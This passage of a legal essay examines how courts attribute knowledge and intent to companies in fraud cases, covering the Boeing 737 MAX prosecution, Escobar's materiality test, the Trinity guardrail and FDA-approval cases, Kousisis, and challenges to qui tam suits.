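The notice also covers two ways a company can appear cooperative while keeping a decision-maker uninformed. A company should not keep material information from its patent lawyers by walling them off from the lawyers seeking FDA approval. It also cannot satisfy its duty by sending the examiner the FDA's public list of legal challenges to drug patents. The list does not explain the grounds for each challenge, so the company has to supply the underlying documents. By that standard, the valve firm that wrote "The design office has our full test record" would not have done enough.

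Some patent lawyers objected to the notice. Chun (2022) wrote in *Get Your Story Straight* that it "goes far beyond requiring candor". Kowatek's *The Campaign Against Pharma Companies Creates New Level of Uncertainty*, an article on a practitioner's blog, accepted that inconsistent statements are wrong but argued that the duty to look for them conflicts with Federal Circuit law. These lawyers are concerned about fair notice, because a lawyer who must search an FDA file for contradictions may not know how far to search. The Patent Office asks for an inquiry that is reasonable under the circumstances, which leaves that question open. The question is harder for a lawyer who has never seen the FDA file than it would have been for Rubin, who helped write both applications.

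## Whose knowledge and intent make a submission deceptive

Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had conspired to deceive the AEG. In March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, of fraud over the same events, and prosecutors charged nobody else at the company. Boeing has therefore accepted responsibility for a deception, but no court has found that any individual committed it. Whether these outcomes are consistent depends on whose knowledge and intent count as the company's.

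### The trial of Mark Forkner

In October 2021, prosecutors charged Forkner with two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts and four counts of wire fraud. In the Justice Department's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*, they accused him of giving the AEG "materially false, inaccurate, and incomplete information" about MCAS.

Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the first two counts before the trial. They concerned false statements about an aircraft "part", which the statute defines with a list of items such as engines, propellers and frames. Business Recorder quotes his ruling that MCAS was "intangible computer code" and so not a part. The ruling did not concern what Forkner knew, but it left prosecutors with the less direct case of wire fraud, which requires a scheme to get money or property. They had to prove that Forkner had misled the AEG as part of a scheme to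 defraud the airlines that bought the aircraft.

The main question at trial was whether Forkner had learned that MCAS worked at low speeds. Prosecutors relied on his chat about the simulator session in November 2016. According to AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*, David Loffing, a senior Boeing engineer, testified that Forkner phoned him some time after that session to ask whether MCAS now operated at low speeds, and that he told Forkner it did.

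Stacey Klein, who led the AEG's work on pilot training for the MAX, told the jury that she had relied on Forkner to tell her about design changes, Courthouse News reported. She said that he had lied, and that he had repeatedly told her pilots would never meet the conditions in which MCAS activated.

Forkner's lawyers replied that he learned about the expansion only after the Lion Air crash, because Boeing's engineers had not told him. Their only witness, Boeing test pilot and engineer Barry St. Germain, testified that Forkner had reported the simulator's behaviour as a malfunction, and that he had followed up the report and had the fault fixed. St. Germain also said that MCAS could not have activated in the conditions Forkner was simulating. The lawyers added that Boeing had sent Forkner an engineering document describing the original MCAS and kept sending his group the same version without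 ever updating it. They also pointed out that nobody had produced an email, text or memo mentioning the telephone call.

The chat and the fault report can be reconciled. On 15 November Forkner seems to have thought that he had given the AEG wrong information. If he then decided that the simulator was at fault, he might have believed the original description again by the time he asked the AEG to delete MCAS a week later. His conclusion on 15 November would have been correct even though the simulator was faulty, and he would have had a sensible reason to abandon it.

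The call would rule this out for any request that Forkner made after it. But the jury had only Loffing's testimony about it, and he belonged to the engineering side that the defence blamed for keeping Forkner uninformed. Boeing's admissions describe such a conversation, but they bind only Boeing. Klein could describe what Forkner had told her but not what he knew when he said it, so her accusation that he lied depended on other evidence.

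The defence also argued that the FAA knew about the change and that it was immaterial, as Forkner's lawyers summarised in Gerger Hennessy Martin's *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (2022). The claim that the FAA knew gained some support after the trial. At a hearing in August 2022, O'Connor said that Klein "lacks credibility", although he assumed that she had testified honestly. His reasons, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Transcript of Evidentiary Hearing* (2022), were that she had missed meetings she should have attended and had done badly under cross-examination.

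Boeing (2024) wrote in a later court filing that its staff had used those same meetings to brief the FAA on the full scope of MCAS. If so, the AEG had a chance to learn about the change, and it seems less likely that the company set out to hide it. But someone who knows that an official missed a briefing can still deceive her by repeating the old description.

The claim that the change was immaterial is harder to accept. Klein testified that if the AEG had known, it would have had to redo its evaluation of pilot training. After the crashes, the FAA did require simulator training for the MAX, although by then it had other reasons to be cautious.

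### What an acquittal shows

The jurors acquitted Forkner of all four remaining counts in less than two hours. He had not testified, according to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*, and O'Connor had told the jurors not to hold that against him.

An acquittal means prosecutors failed to prove at least one element of each charge beyond reasonable doubt. The jurors gave no reasons, so they may have doubted the telephone call, thought the FAA already knew, or seen no fraud on the airlines. They did not find that Forkner had been honest, and they did not have to decide whether Boeing had deceived the AEG. AviationPros reported that Richard Reed, a former FAA safety engineer, agreed with the verdict but called Forkner "certainly not innocent".

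A different standard of proof can lead to a different result. O'Connor, who had presided over Forkner's trial, found after the August hearing that Boeing's offence had directly harmed the families of the crash victims. For this finding, he needed only to conclude that the harm was more likely than not, and he had Boeing's admissions before him.

A jury can even acquit employees and convict their employer in the same trial, as happened in the leading US case on corporate knowledge.

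### A bank and its tellers

In the 1980s, US banks had to report customers' cash transactions of more than $10,000. Between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough made 31 withdrawals above that threshold from one branch of the Bank of New England. Each time, he handed a single teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and took the cash in one lump sum. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until a grand jury subpoenaed it in 1985. In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), the First Circuit upheld the bank's conviction on 31 counts. McDonough and two former head tellers were also tried, but none of them was convicted.

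The bank's failure to report was a crime only if it was willful. The trial judge told the jurors to treat the bank's knowledge as the total of what its employees knew through their jobs. If employee A knew one part of the reporting rule, B another and C a third, then "the bank knows them all". The bank objected that this instruction allowed a jury to convict it merely for poor internal communication. The appeals judges replied that large companies divide information among their staff, and that a company cannot plead innocence by arguing that no single employee had put the information together.

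In the judge's example, the pieces of knowledge were parts of a legal rule, so combining them under this collective-knowledge doctrine showed only that the bank knew the rule. Prosecutors still had to prove that an employee had willfully failed to file a report or that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty.

They had evidence of both. A former teller testified that a head teller knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable but once chose not to report him because he was "a good customer". Other staff suspected he was a bookmaker, and nobody asked whether the bank should report him. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026) conclude in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* that the conviction seemingly rested on the head teller's intent and not on collective knowledge. They may be right, but the jury had acquitted that head teller of aiding the offence,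 and the appeals court also relied on the evidence of indifference.

### Adding up knowledge but not intent

Suppose the valve firm's technician saw both failures but knew nothing about the application, and the employee who wrote "eight successful tests" didn't know about either one. If a court combines their knowledge, the firm knew that it ran ten tests and reported eight. But neither employee intended to mislead anyone, because the technician told the agency nothing and the writer believed the report was complete.

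A company ordinarily commits a crime only through an employee who meets every element of the offence while doing their job and acting at least partly for the company's benefit. Nyquist and colleagues describe a company much like the valve firm, in which one employee certifies that there is no conflict of interest while another knows there is one. The company has made a false statement to the government, but it may not have committed a crime.

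The D.C. Circuit (2010) dealt with similar facts in a civil case against Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC). SAIC advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactively contaminated materials, and its contracts required it to disclose conflicts of interest. It also worked for companies with a stake in that recycling. The trial judge told the jurors to combine what all of SAIC's employees knew "into one collective pool of information". They found the company liable under the False Claims Act, and it owed about $6.5 million in trebled damages and penalties.

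The appeals court threw out that part of the verdict. The instruction allowed jurors to find fraud even if no employee knew about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if SAIC had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The judges quoted another court's warning against "piecing together scraps of 'innocent' knowledge". They upheld the separate breach-of-contract finding, which did not depend on anyone's state of mind. They also thought a properly instructed jury could have found fraud, because some employees apparently knew of both the duty to disclose and the other clients.

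Criminal courts have been just as wary. In 2015 a federal court in California refused to dismiss charges against Pacific Gas and Electric, although a prosecutor had told the grand jury that the company could act willfully through its employees collectively. At the end of the trial, however, the court told jurors they could find that the company had acted willfully only if a particular employee had done so. The Justice Department has since become more cautious too. In June 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of its criminal division, said that prosecutors of foreign bribery should focus on individual misconduct and not on "collective knowledge theories". Exceptions remain possible, and a later administration could reverse the policy.

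A company that objects when prosecutors combine what its different employees knew is in a weak position to defend itself by combining what different employees of the agency knew. Boeing would have been using that defense if it had argued that the FAA knew about the new MCAS.

### What the speaker actually believed

Even if one employee has all the facts, the company may argue that its statement was true on some reasonable reading. Two pharmacy companies, SuperValu and Safeway, made this argument. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health-insurance programmes, often pay a pharmacy no more than its "usual and customary" price for a drug. Whistleblowers accused the companies of reporting their full retail prices as usual and customary while running discount programmes. They had evidence that the companies believed they should have reported the discounted prices and tried to hide them from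 regulators. A federal appeals court still ruled for the companies, because a reasonable person could have read the phrase in their favour.

In the Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023), the justices unanimously rejected that approach. Scienter under the False Claims Act depends on what the defendant believed when it submitted the claim, and a reading that it thought of afterwards is no defence. The justices also explained the three states of mind that the Act covers:

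- Actual knowledge means being aware that the claim is false.
- Deliberate ignorance means being aware of a substantial risk that the claim is false and intentionally avoiding finding out.
- Reckless disregard means being conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the claim is false and submitting it anyway.

Prosecutors did not charge Forkner under the False Claims Act, but the justices in SuperValu based their reading of it on the general law of fraud, so their test is useful for judging his sentence about MCAS being "outside normal operating envelope". The defence that the sentence was still true after MCAS was expanded helps Forkner only if he meant it in that sense when he wrote it. But the test protects him if he sincerely believed that the simulator had malfunctioned, even if a more careful pilot would have checked. The justices did not have to decide whose beliefs count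 as a company's when its employees believe different things.

SuperValu avoided liability in March 2025, when a jury found that it had knowingly submitted false claims but that these had caused the government no damage. The trial judge had told the jurors that the whistleblowers needed to prove both the knowing submission of false claims and damage, according to Arnold & Porter's *No Cause for Concern* (2025). The judge later refused to order a new trial, Bloomberg Law's *SuperValu Stops Whistleblowers' Bid for New Trial in Fraud Case* (2025) reported. In the SAIC case, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit had written that a company owes civil penalties for false claims even if the government proves no damage.

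### When nobody writing has the whole test log

Suppose the valve firm tests its valves at two sites, and the second site records its two tests, both failures, under a new part number. The employee writing the application searches under the old number and finds eight successes. She asks the laboratory whether the list is complete, and it checks the same records and says yes. The official receives a half-truth, but no employee has committed fraud, and by the reasoning in the SAIC case, neither has the firm.

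But if the writer later learns of the other two tests and again tells the agency that the valve has had "eight successful tests", she is no longer making an honest mistake, and the firm is no longer innocent.

If the writer knew about the second site but never thought to ask it for results, she was careless, but the False Claims Act does not punish negligence. The D.C. Circuit noted that Congress wanted to give contractors only a "limited duty to inquire". If a colleague had mentioned that the second site was "having trouble with the valve", and the writer remembered this when she sent the application, she was aware of a risk and probably reckless. Her application would be identical in both cases, so a court would have to work out what she had in mind, much as Forkner's jury had to decide whether to believe Loffing about the telephone call.

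A reporting rule could make the firm liable even if no individual writer was reckless. If the law required firms to report every test, and managers had ignored repeated warnings that one site's results were going missing, prosecutors could argue that the firm was flagrantly indifferent, as they did with the Bank of New England.

A manager could also divide the information on purpose. Suppose he tells the second site to keep failed tests in a database that the writers cannot open, and tells the writers not to call the laboratory. The technicians record everything honestly, and the writers report everything they can see. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* traces the collective-knowledge doctrine to the danger that managers could separate their staff so that no employee ever knew enough to be guilty. But the manager in this example is also an employee. He knows about the failures and the application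 and intends to mislead the agency, so the firm is responsible through him, and there is no need to add up what others know.

A manager who set up the barrier before the first test and never learned the results is harder to judge. If he knew that there could well be failures and made sure that nobody writing to the agency would see them, he fits the Supreme Court's description of deliberate ignorance. The D.C. Circuit applied similar reasoning to companies. If a contractor's structure kept it from learning facts that made its claims false, a court may treat that as evidence of deliberate ignorance or recklessness.

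Firms also have good reasons to divide information, such as protecting trade secrets or letting specialists focus on their work. One way to tell whether a division is innocent is to check whether only favorable results are shared across it. If the writers could see every success at the second site but none of the failures, the firm could hardly claim that it was protecting trade secrets. It would also help to know whether anyone had complained about missing results and how managers responded. Nyquist and colleagues advise companies to avoid even appearing to take advantage of such divisions, because prosecutors may regard the divisions as intentional.

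### The risks of putting Boeing on trial

Boeing accepted that Forkner and his colleague themselves knew about the expansion and hid it, so its admissions do not rely on collective knowledge. If Forkner's defence was right, the engineers knew about the expansion but did not tell the AEG, and Forkner wrote to the AEG without knowing. Adding their knowledge together would not create the agreement to deceive that section 371 requires. Boeing would have been careless, unless somebody had deliberately kept Forkner uninformed. Nothing in its agreements with prosecutors suggests that anyone did.

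When Boeing asked O'Connor in August 2024 to accept its guilty plea despite the families' objections, it described the risks of a trial. Prosecutors would first have to prove that the company had materially breached the 2021 agreement. They would then have to rely on almost the same evidence that had failed against Forkner, including the testimony of an FAA official whom the judge did not find credible. A government lawyer had told O'Connor in May 2022 that the government's position "has not improved" since it charged the company.

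Boeing could also try to keep its signed admissions out of evidence. Even if Boeing failed, prosecutors would need other evidence to support the admissions, because US federal courts do not convict on a confession alone.

Boeing said that both sides faced risk at trial but wrote much less about its own. Its main problem was its confession. Lawyers for the families argued that the government could hardly have had a stronger case, and Boeing would have had to explain why it had accepted as true a statement that it now wanted a jury to doubt. Boeing also had a motive to stress the weaknesses in the prosecution's evidence, because it was defending a plea deal that the families considered too lenient.

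In the same filing, Boeing pointed out that the 2021 agreement had attributed the misconduct to two technical pilots and cleared senior management of taking part. That account leaves out the engineers and managers who knew about the redesign and did not make sure the AEG heard about it. Unless one of them meant to keep the AEG uninformed or knowingly ignored the risk, they were at most negligent, which is not enough for fraud.

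## Implied certification and materiality after Escobar

Besides proof of what a company's employees knew, a fraud case requires proof that the company misrepresented a fact and that the fact mattered to the government's decision. In False Claims Act cases, courts assess misrepresentation and materiality using Universal Health Services v. Escobar (2016), which concerned bills that described a patient's treatment but omitted the failings of the staff who provided it.

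### A clinic and its bills

Yarushka Rivera, a Massachusetts teenager whose treatment was paid for by Medicaid, received counselling for five years at Arbour, a mental health clinic owned by a subsidiary of Universal Health Services. According to the Supreme Court's *Universal Health Servs. v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016), she reacted badly in May 2009 to a drug the clinic had prescribed after diagnosing her with bipolar disorder, and was hospitalised after a seizure. In October she had another seizure and died, aged 17.

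An Arbour counsellor then told her mother and stepfather, Carmen Correa and Julio Escobar, that few of the clinic's staff had licences. They discovered that only one of the five people who had treated Yarushka was properly licensed. The woman who diagnosed her claimed to be a psychologist with a doctorate, but her degree came from an unaccredited internet college and the state had refused her a licence. The supposed psychiatrist who prescribed the drug was a nurse with no authority to prescribe without supervision. About 23 employees were counselling patients and prescribing drugs without a licence or supervision. No court had tested these allegations when the case reached the Supreme Court, so the justices assumed they were true.

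Arbour billed Medicaid with payment codes for services such as individual and family therapy. Its staff also used identification numbers that corresponded to job titles. The payment codes were literally accurate, because Yarushka had attended the sessions. Some of the identification numbers were worse than half-truths. One employee had registered as a clinical social worker without the necessary credentials, which looks like an ordinary false statement.

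Correa and Escobar sued under the Act's *qui tam* provisions, which allow a private person, called a relator, to sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. The government declined to join them. Their suit relied on implied certification, the theory that a claim for government payment can misrepresent compliance with rules it does not mention. Federal appeals courts disagreed about this theory. The Seventh Circuit rejected it, and the Second Circuit accepted it only where the government had expressly made compliance with the rule a condition of payment. The D.C. Circuit had not required the condition to be express in its SAIC decision.

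### What a request for payment implies

The family and the government argued that anyone who submits a claim implies that they are legally entitled to the money. Universal Health answered that submitting a claim does not imply this, so its silence about licences could be fraudulent only if it had a special duty to speak. The first view would make every undisclosed breach of an important rule a misrepresentation, and the second would treat Arbour's silence as a pure omission.

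The justices unanimously decided the case on a narrower ground, the common-law rule on half-truths. One of their examples was the two streets in Junius. Another was a man who applied for a college teaching job with a résumé that listed his earlier jobs and then his "retirement", without saying that he had spent it in prison for a $12 million bank fraud. Someone who learned that a social worker had counselled a teenager at a Massachusetts clinic would probably conclude that the social worker had the required qualifications and training. Arbour's codes and job titles gave that false impression.

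The Supreme Court therefore held that implied certification can support liability "at least where two conditions are satisfied". The first is that the claim makes specific representations about the goods or services, in addition to requesting payment. The second is that the defendant's failure to disclose a breach of a material requirement makes those representations misleading half-truths.

Universal Health's fallback argument was that a partial disclosure misleads only if it reveals something unfavourable, as the seller in Junius did by admitting to two of the three streets. The justices disagreed, quoting the Restatement's view that a statement containing only favourable facts can be just as false. This matters for the valve firm because "eight successful tests" contains nothing unfavourable.

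The Court expressly left open whether every claim for payment implies that the money is due. A bill from Arbour showing only a patient's name and an amount would have raised that question. A plumber's bill implies that the plumber did the work, but it is much less clear that it also implies compliance with every plumbing regulation. The government's theory is persuasive about entitlement in general, but a further step is needed to show that a claim implies compliance with a particular rule. In Arbour's case, the payment codes supplied that step.

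Appeals courts have struggled with the words "at least", which could mean that other kinds of claim also qualify. The Ninth Circuit treats both conditions as mandatory. In Rose v. Stephens Institute (2018), its judges doubted that Escobar required this but considered themselves bound by decisions their court had made since Escobar. The Fourth Circuit took a broader view in a 2017 case against Triple Canopy, a security contractor at an air base in Iraq. The government alleged that Triple Canopy had billed it for guards who could not meet the contract's marksmanship standard. The invoices did little more than charge for guards, but the judges let the case proceed because anyone reading the invoices would assume that the guards could shoot.

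The disagreement may matter less than it seems, because a court can often find a specific representation in a very short bill. The word "guard" on a bill can be specific if the contract defines what a guard must be able to do. The disagreement would matter most when a contractor asks for the next instalment under a contract without describing any work.

### When a violation matters to payment

A misleading bill creates liability only if the omitted fact was material to the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court wrote that materiality concerns the effect on the "likely or actual behavior" of the person who receives the statement. In tort law, a fact can be material because a reasonable person would attach importance to it, or because the speaker knows that the recipient does. The colour of the valve firm's test bench could therefore be material if the firm knew that the official cared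 about it, even if a reasonable person would not.

The justices called the standard "demanding" and described how different kinds of evidence bear on it.

| Evidence | Effect on materiality |
|---|---|
| The government labelled the rule a condition of payment | Relevant, but does not settle the question |
| The government had the option of refusing to pay | Not enough by itself |
| The violation was minor or insubstantial | Rules materiality out |
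| The defendant knew that the government consistently refuses to pay when contractors break this rule | Supports materiality |
| The government regularly pays such claims in full despite knowing of violations, and has signalled no change | Strong evidence against |
| The government paid this particular claim in full despite knowing of the violation | Very strong evidence against |

Universal Health wanted liability to depend on whether the government had expressly labeled a rule a condition of payment, so that companies would have fair notice of which rules could lead to triple damages. The justices replied with the example of a government that orders guns without specifying that they must shoot. A seller who knows that the government routinely cancels contracts for guns that don't shoot knows that this condition is material, even if the contract doesn't state it. And if the label were decisive,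 the government might attach it to every rule. Medical providers already face thousands of rules, and labeling them all would not tell providers which ones to worry about.

In Escobar, the Supreme Court also rejected the government's reading of the False Claims Act as "extraordinarily expansive". At the hearing, the government's lawyer accepted that if a contract for health services required American-made staplers, a provider that billed for the services without disclosing its foreign staplers would violate the Act, even if the government routinely paid such bills knowing about the staplers.

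The gun and stapler examples are easy because only the gun's defect goes to the heart of the purchase. For cases between them, the Court borrowed a test from Junius, under which a fact is material if nobody could reasonably say that the buyer would have signed the contract after learning of it. In a footnote, the Court also quoted Junius's statement that the misrepresentation there "went to the very essence of the bargain". The Court did not say whether a fact must always meet that description to be material, and prosecutors and defendants were still arguing about it nine years later.

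Under the Act, a fact that is capable of influencing payment is material even if the officials who learned of it ignored it. Evidence about what the government did after learning the truth therefore fits a little awkwardly with the statute. Courts have dealt with this by treating the officials' behaviour as evidence of whether such a fact tends to influence payment, which is sensible as long as the officials actually knew about the violation and were free to act on it.

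The justices sent the case back without deciding whether Arbour's violations were material, though they hinted that the family had a good argument. According to Judge Higginbotham's summary in *United States ex rel. Harman v. Trinity Industries Inc* (2017), the First Circuit again allowed the family's case to proceed. It found no evidence that the relevant agency actually knew of the violations when it paid the claims, so the payments did not suggest that the agency thought the licences unimportant.

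### One inch of guardrail

In Higginbotham's own case, the government did know. A guardrail with a blunt end can spear a car that hits it head-on. Engineers at the Texas A&M Transportation Institute designed an end piece called the ET-Plus, which flattens the rail and pushes it away from the car. Trinity Industries manufactured it, and the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) reimbursed states for installing it.

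In 2005 Trinity narrowed a channel inside the ET-Plus from five inches to four and made related changes. That May the institute crash-tested the product for use with taller guardrails and wrote a report, which Trinity passed on to the FHWA. The report described the changes made for the extra height but not the narrower channel. An official reading it would naturally have assumed that it covered all the important changes, so it resembled the seller's list of two streets. Trinity said that it had sent the institute a drawing of the new part and that the institute had mistakenly left it out of the report.

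Joshua Harman, a former customer and competitor of Trinity, collected ET-Plus units from around the country and concluded that the changes were causing accidents. He presented his findings to the FHWA in January 2012 and sued under the False Claims Act that March. The government declined to join the suit. One of his best pieces of evidence was a 2004 email in which a Trinity vice president estimated that the narrower channel would save $2 a unit, or $50,000 a year, and thought the company could make the change "with no announcement". The appeals judges were unimpressed, because the saving was tiny for a company of Trinity's size and because Trinity had planned to ask the institute's engineers first, and did so.

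In June 2014, shortly before the trial, the FHWA confirmed in a memorandum that the 2005 tests had used the four-inch version and that the ET-Plus had been continuously eligible for federal money since September 2005. After a mistrial, a second jury still found in October that Trinity had defrauded the government. It put the loss at $175 million, roughly what the government had paid for the units minus their scrap value. The judge tripled that sum and added a penalty of $8,250 for each of 16,771 false claims, which brought the judgment to $663,360,750.

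The Fifth Circuit threw out the whole award in September 2017. Higginbotham wrote that when the government keeps paying after it learns of an alleged fraud, the relator has a much heavier burden in proving materiality, though continued payment does not automatically end the case. Here the FHWA had gone further and explicitly reaffirmed its approval. The judges also doubted whether Trinity had said anything false or acted knowingly, but did not need to decide either point.

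Harman replied that the FHWA had never learned the whole truth, because Trinity had not told it about five failed crash tests of the end piece in a flared arrangement. This argument was sound in principle, because officials cannot tolerate something they don't know about, but the facts did not support it. The judges thought those tests did not show how the ET-Plus performed, and Harman's own presentation to the FHWA had covered the narrower channel and most of the other changes.

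A harder problem with this evidence is that the government faced a different choice in 2014 than in 2005. An agency can easily refuse to approve a new part, but withdrawing approval from one already on roads across the country is expensive and embarrassing. A prospectus for investors in Harman's business estimated that a recall would mean replacing about a million units. An agency that declines to withdraw approval might still have rejected the part, or demanded more tests, if it had known about the change at the start.

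Higginbotham answered that the government has every reason to reject a product that might kill people, so its decision to keep one deserves particular weight. The later evidence also favoured Trinity. After the verdict, the FHWA ordered independent crash tests, helped set up a task force that examined more than a thousand installed units, and left its approval in place. The objection is stronger when an agency has kept paying without investigating or explaining why.

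Other appeals courts have relied on continued payment. In a Seventh Circuit case about a helicopter part, an employee of the manufacturer made a false statement to a government investigator. The investigator said he had not been misled, and the government kept buying the part after learning how the company really made it. In a D.C. Circuit case, a military contractor had allegedly inflated the number of soldiers using its recreation centres. Auditors investigated the allegation and disallowed none of the costs, and the contractor kept receiving a fee for exceptional performance.

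These decisions help companies when officials learn of their violations and do not object. They offer no protection to a company that is still hiding a violation, because officials who don't know about it cannot show that they consider it unimportant.

### One agency approves and another pays

The FHWA both approved the guardrail and controlled the money. For medicines and medical devices, the FDA decides what companies may sell, while the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) pays for much of what doctors use. CMS generally pays only for devices that the FDA has approved, so a company that misleads the FDA can get money from CMS without telling CMS anything false.

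Jeffrey D'Agostino, a former sales representative, made this accusation against the device maker ev3 and its subsidiary MTI. Their product Onyx is a liquid that doctors inject into malformed blood vessels in the brain, where it forms a plug that makes later surgery safer. D'Agostino alleged that MTI had misled the FDA before the agency approved Onyx in July 2005. According to him, MTI sought approval for one narrow use while planning to promote others, promised more thorough training for doctors than it later provided, and left out critical safety information about the Onyx molecule, which another company had used in an acid reflux device that later had to come off the market.

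The training seemed to matter a great deal to the FDA. Members of its advisory panel called it "critically important", and some said they would recommend withdrawing approval if MTI ignored their advice about monitoring. D'Agostino claimed to have seen training sessions as short as four hours.

In *D'Agostino v. ev3, Inc*, Judge Kayatta (2016) wrote for the First Circuit that the case could not go ahead even if all this was true. A relator has to prove causation as well as materiality, and D'Agostino had alleged only that the statements "could have" influenced the FDA. If the FDA would have approved Onyx anyway, CMS would have paid the same bills, and the deception would have cost the government nothing. In the six years since D'Agostino had raised his allegations, the FDA had not withdrawn its approval or demanded a recall or a new label.

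Kayatta also doubted that a court could reconstruct what the FDA would have decided. Experts would have to read an official's mind, and it was not obvious which official's, since past and present staff might disagree. He looked instead for an official act by the agency, such as a decision to withdraw approval because of the fraud. Without one, a jury of six could in effect take a product off the market when the FDA saw no reason to. Companies might also respond by overwhelming the FDA with data, or by not applying at all.

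Relators may therefore need to persuade the FDA that it was deceived before they can sue. Even if it was deceived, the FDA may have reasons to leave the approval in place. Patients may depend on the device by then, or new evidence may have shown that it works. Kayatta acknowledged that a relator who alerted the FDA first could lose the reward if the government then brought its own case, but thought this unlikely in practice.

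The FDA's inaction did not mean the government approved of everything ev3 had done. The company later entered a criminal plea over Onyx. According to FDA Law Blog's *The Other Shoe Drops on ev3*, the plea showed that the government objected to how ev3 had marketed the product, but it did not necessarily support D'Agostino's claim that the company had obtained approval by fraud.

The First Circuit applied the same rule the following year to a maker of hip implants. In *Nargol v. DePuy Orthopaedics, Inc.*, Judge Kayatta (2017) wrote that the relators could not base their case on false statements the company had allegedly made to win FDA approval. The court let them pursue a different claim, that some of the implants DePuy sold did not match the approved design.

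That difference also helps to explain a Ninth Circuit decision that seems to conflict with D'Agostino's case. Gilead Sciences made three HIV drugs, Emtriva, Truvada and Atripla, which all contained the active ingredient emtricitabine. According to Berger Montague, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, two relators alleged that Gilead had told the FDA it would buy the ingredient from Canada, Germany, the United States and South Korea. They alleged that it instead used an unapproved plant in China for at least two years before the FDA approved the supplier.

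Gilead pointed out that the government had kept paying for the drugs after learning of the alleged violations. In July 2017 the Ninth Circuit nevertheless reversed the dismissal of the case, holding that the relators had adequately alleged both implied certification and materiality, according to Justia's *United States ex rel. Campie v. Gilead Sciences, Inc* (2017). The judges thought that Gilead might have obtained the FDA's approval of the Chinese supplier by fraud, and that the FDA might have had other reasons for leaving the drugs on the market. The two sides also disagreed about what the government had known and when.

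The judges' other reason was that Gilead had allegedly stopped using the unapproved source by the time the government continued to pay. Continuing to pay after a violation has ended does not show that the violation was unimportant. This is a sound limit on the evidence from continued payment, but it would not have helped Harman, because Trinity was still selling the version with the narrower channel.

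FDLI's *United States ex rel. Campie v. Gilead Sciences, Inc* (2018), a commentary from an institute for food and drug lawyers, called the result an "uneasy circuit split" and suggested that the Supreme Court might have to resolve it. The conflict is real but narrower than it looks. D'Agostino complained about how MTI got its approval, while the Gilead relators also complained that patients had received drugs containing an ingredient from a source the FDA had not approved. A court can assess the second complaint by comparing the product with the approval, without guessing what the FDA would have done.

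The Supreme Court declined to hear Gilead's appeal. The government had already told the justices that it would seek the lawsuit's dismissal, partly because the case would burden the FDA with demands for documents and testimony. A trial judge dismissed the case at the government's request in 2019, so no jury decided whether Gilead had deceived anyone.

### Paint, bridges and the essence of the bargain

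In 2025 the Supreme Court returned to materiality in a criminal case. Alpha Painting and Construction and its project manager, Stamatios Kousisis, won work on Philadelphia's Girard Point Bridge and 30th Street Station. One contract was worth $70.3 million to Alpha and its partners, and the other $15 million. Federal grants paid for much of the work, so contractors had to give a share of it to a "disadvantaged business", a small firm whose owners are socially and economically disadvantaged.

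According to the Supreme Court's *Kousisis et al. v. United States* (2025), Kousisis promised to buy about $6.4 million of painting supplies from a qualifying firm called Markias. Markias supplied no paint. It earned about $170,000 for passing invoices and cheques between Alpha and the real suppliers. Alpha did the painting well and made a gross profit of more than $20 million. A jury convicted Alpha and Kousisis of wire fraud. They appealed, arguing that Pennsylvania's transport department had received work worth what it paid.

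The justices upheld the convictions in May 2025, holding that a scheme to obtain money by deception can be wire fraud even if the victim does not end up poorer. Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, relied on materiality to separate fraud from everyday misstatements, and repeated Escobar's description of the requirement as "demanding". She did not say which version of the test applies to wire fraud, because the defendants had not disputed that their lies were material.

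Contrary to what one might expect, the defendants favoured the looser common-law test for materiality, under which a fact is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it. The government proposed the stricter test, under which the fact must go to the essence of the bargain. SCOTUSblog observed that the government is now unlikely to retreat from that position in later fraud cases.

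Two justices applied the stricter test to the same contracts and reached opposite conclusions. Justice Thomas, who wrote the Escobar opinion, doubted that the lies were material. The contracts were for repairing bridges and ran to more than a thousand pages, and the paint supplier's identity had no effect on the repairs. He also suggested that fraud in the disadvantaged-business programme was so common that a reasonable contractor might conclude the government did not really care about it.

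Justice Sotomayor thought the lies were plainly material. Of 17 warranties in the documents, only the one on disadvantaged businesses said that breaking it would be a material breach. The state's federal funding also depended on the requirement, and the projects could not have gone ahead as planned without that funding. She rejected the argument about widespread fraud because nothing showed that the state had knowingly paid contractors who broke the rule. If the state had not cared, Kousisis would have had no reason to go to such trouble to hide what he was doing.

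Sotomayor has the better argument about widespread fraud. Escobar treats payment as evidence against materiality when officials actually knew of a violation. Payment by officials who knew only that some contractors cheat is much weaker evidence. If the two were treated alike, the more companies deceived an agency, the harder it would be to hold any of them responsible.

The essence test should be easy to meet when a company hides a dangerous defect, but it is less helpful when the company has broken a reporting rule and the product works. Suppose the government buys valves under a contract that requires the company to report every test, and the company leaves out two failures that its engineers later trace to a faulty gauge. On Thomas's approach, the government got the working valves it bargained for. An official might reply that the full test record was part of the bargain, because without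 it nobody outside the company could judge whether the gauge was really to blame.

### Who can sue

Private relators brought the cases against Universal Health, Trinity and ev3, and the government declined to join any of them. No court would have ruled on these cases if the Constitution did not permit such suits. In September 2024, Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a federal judge in Florida, became the first to strike down the False Claims Act's *qui tam* provisions, which allow such suits, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Battle Continues* (2026). Her ruling built on concerns that Justices Thomas, Kavanaugh and Barrett had expressed in an earlier case, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026).

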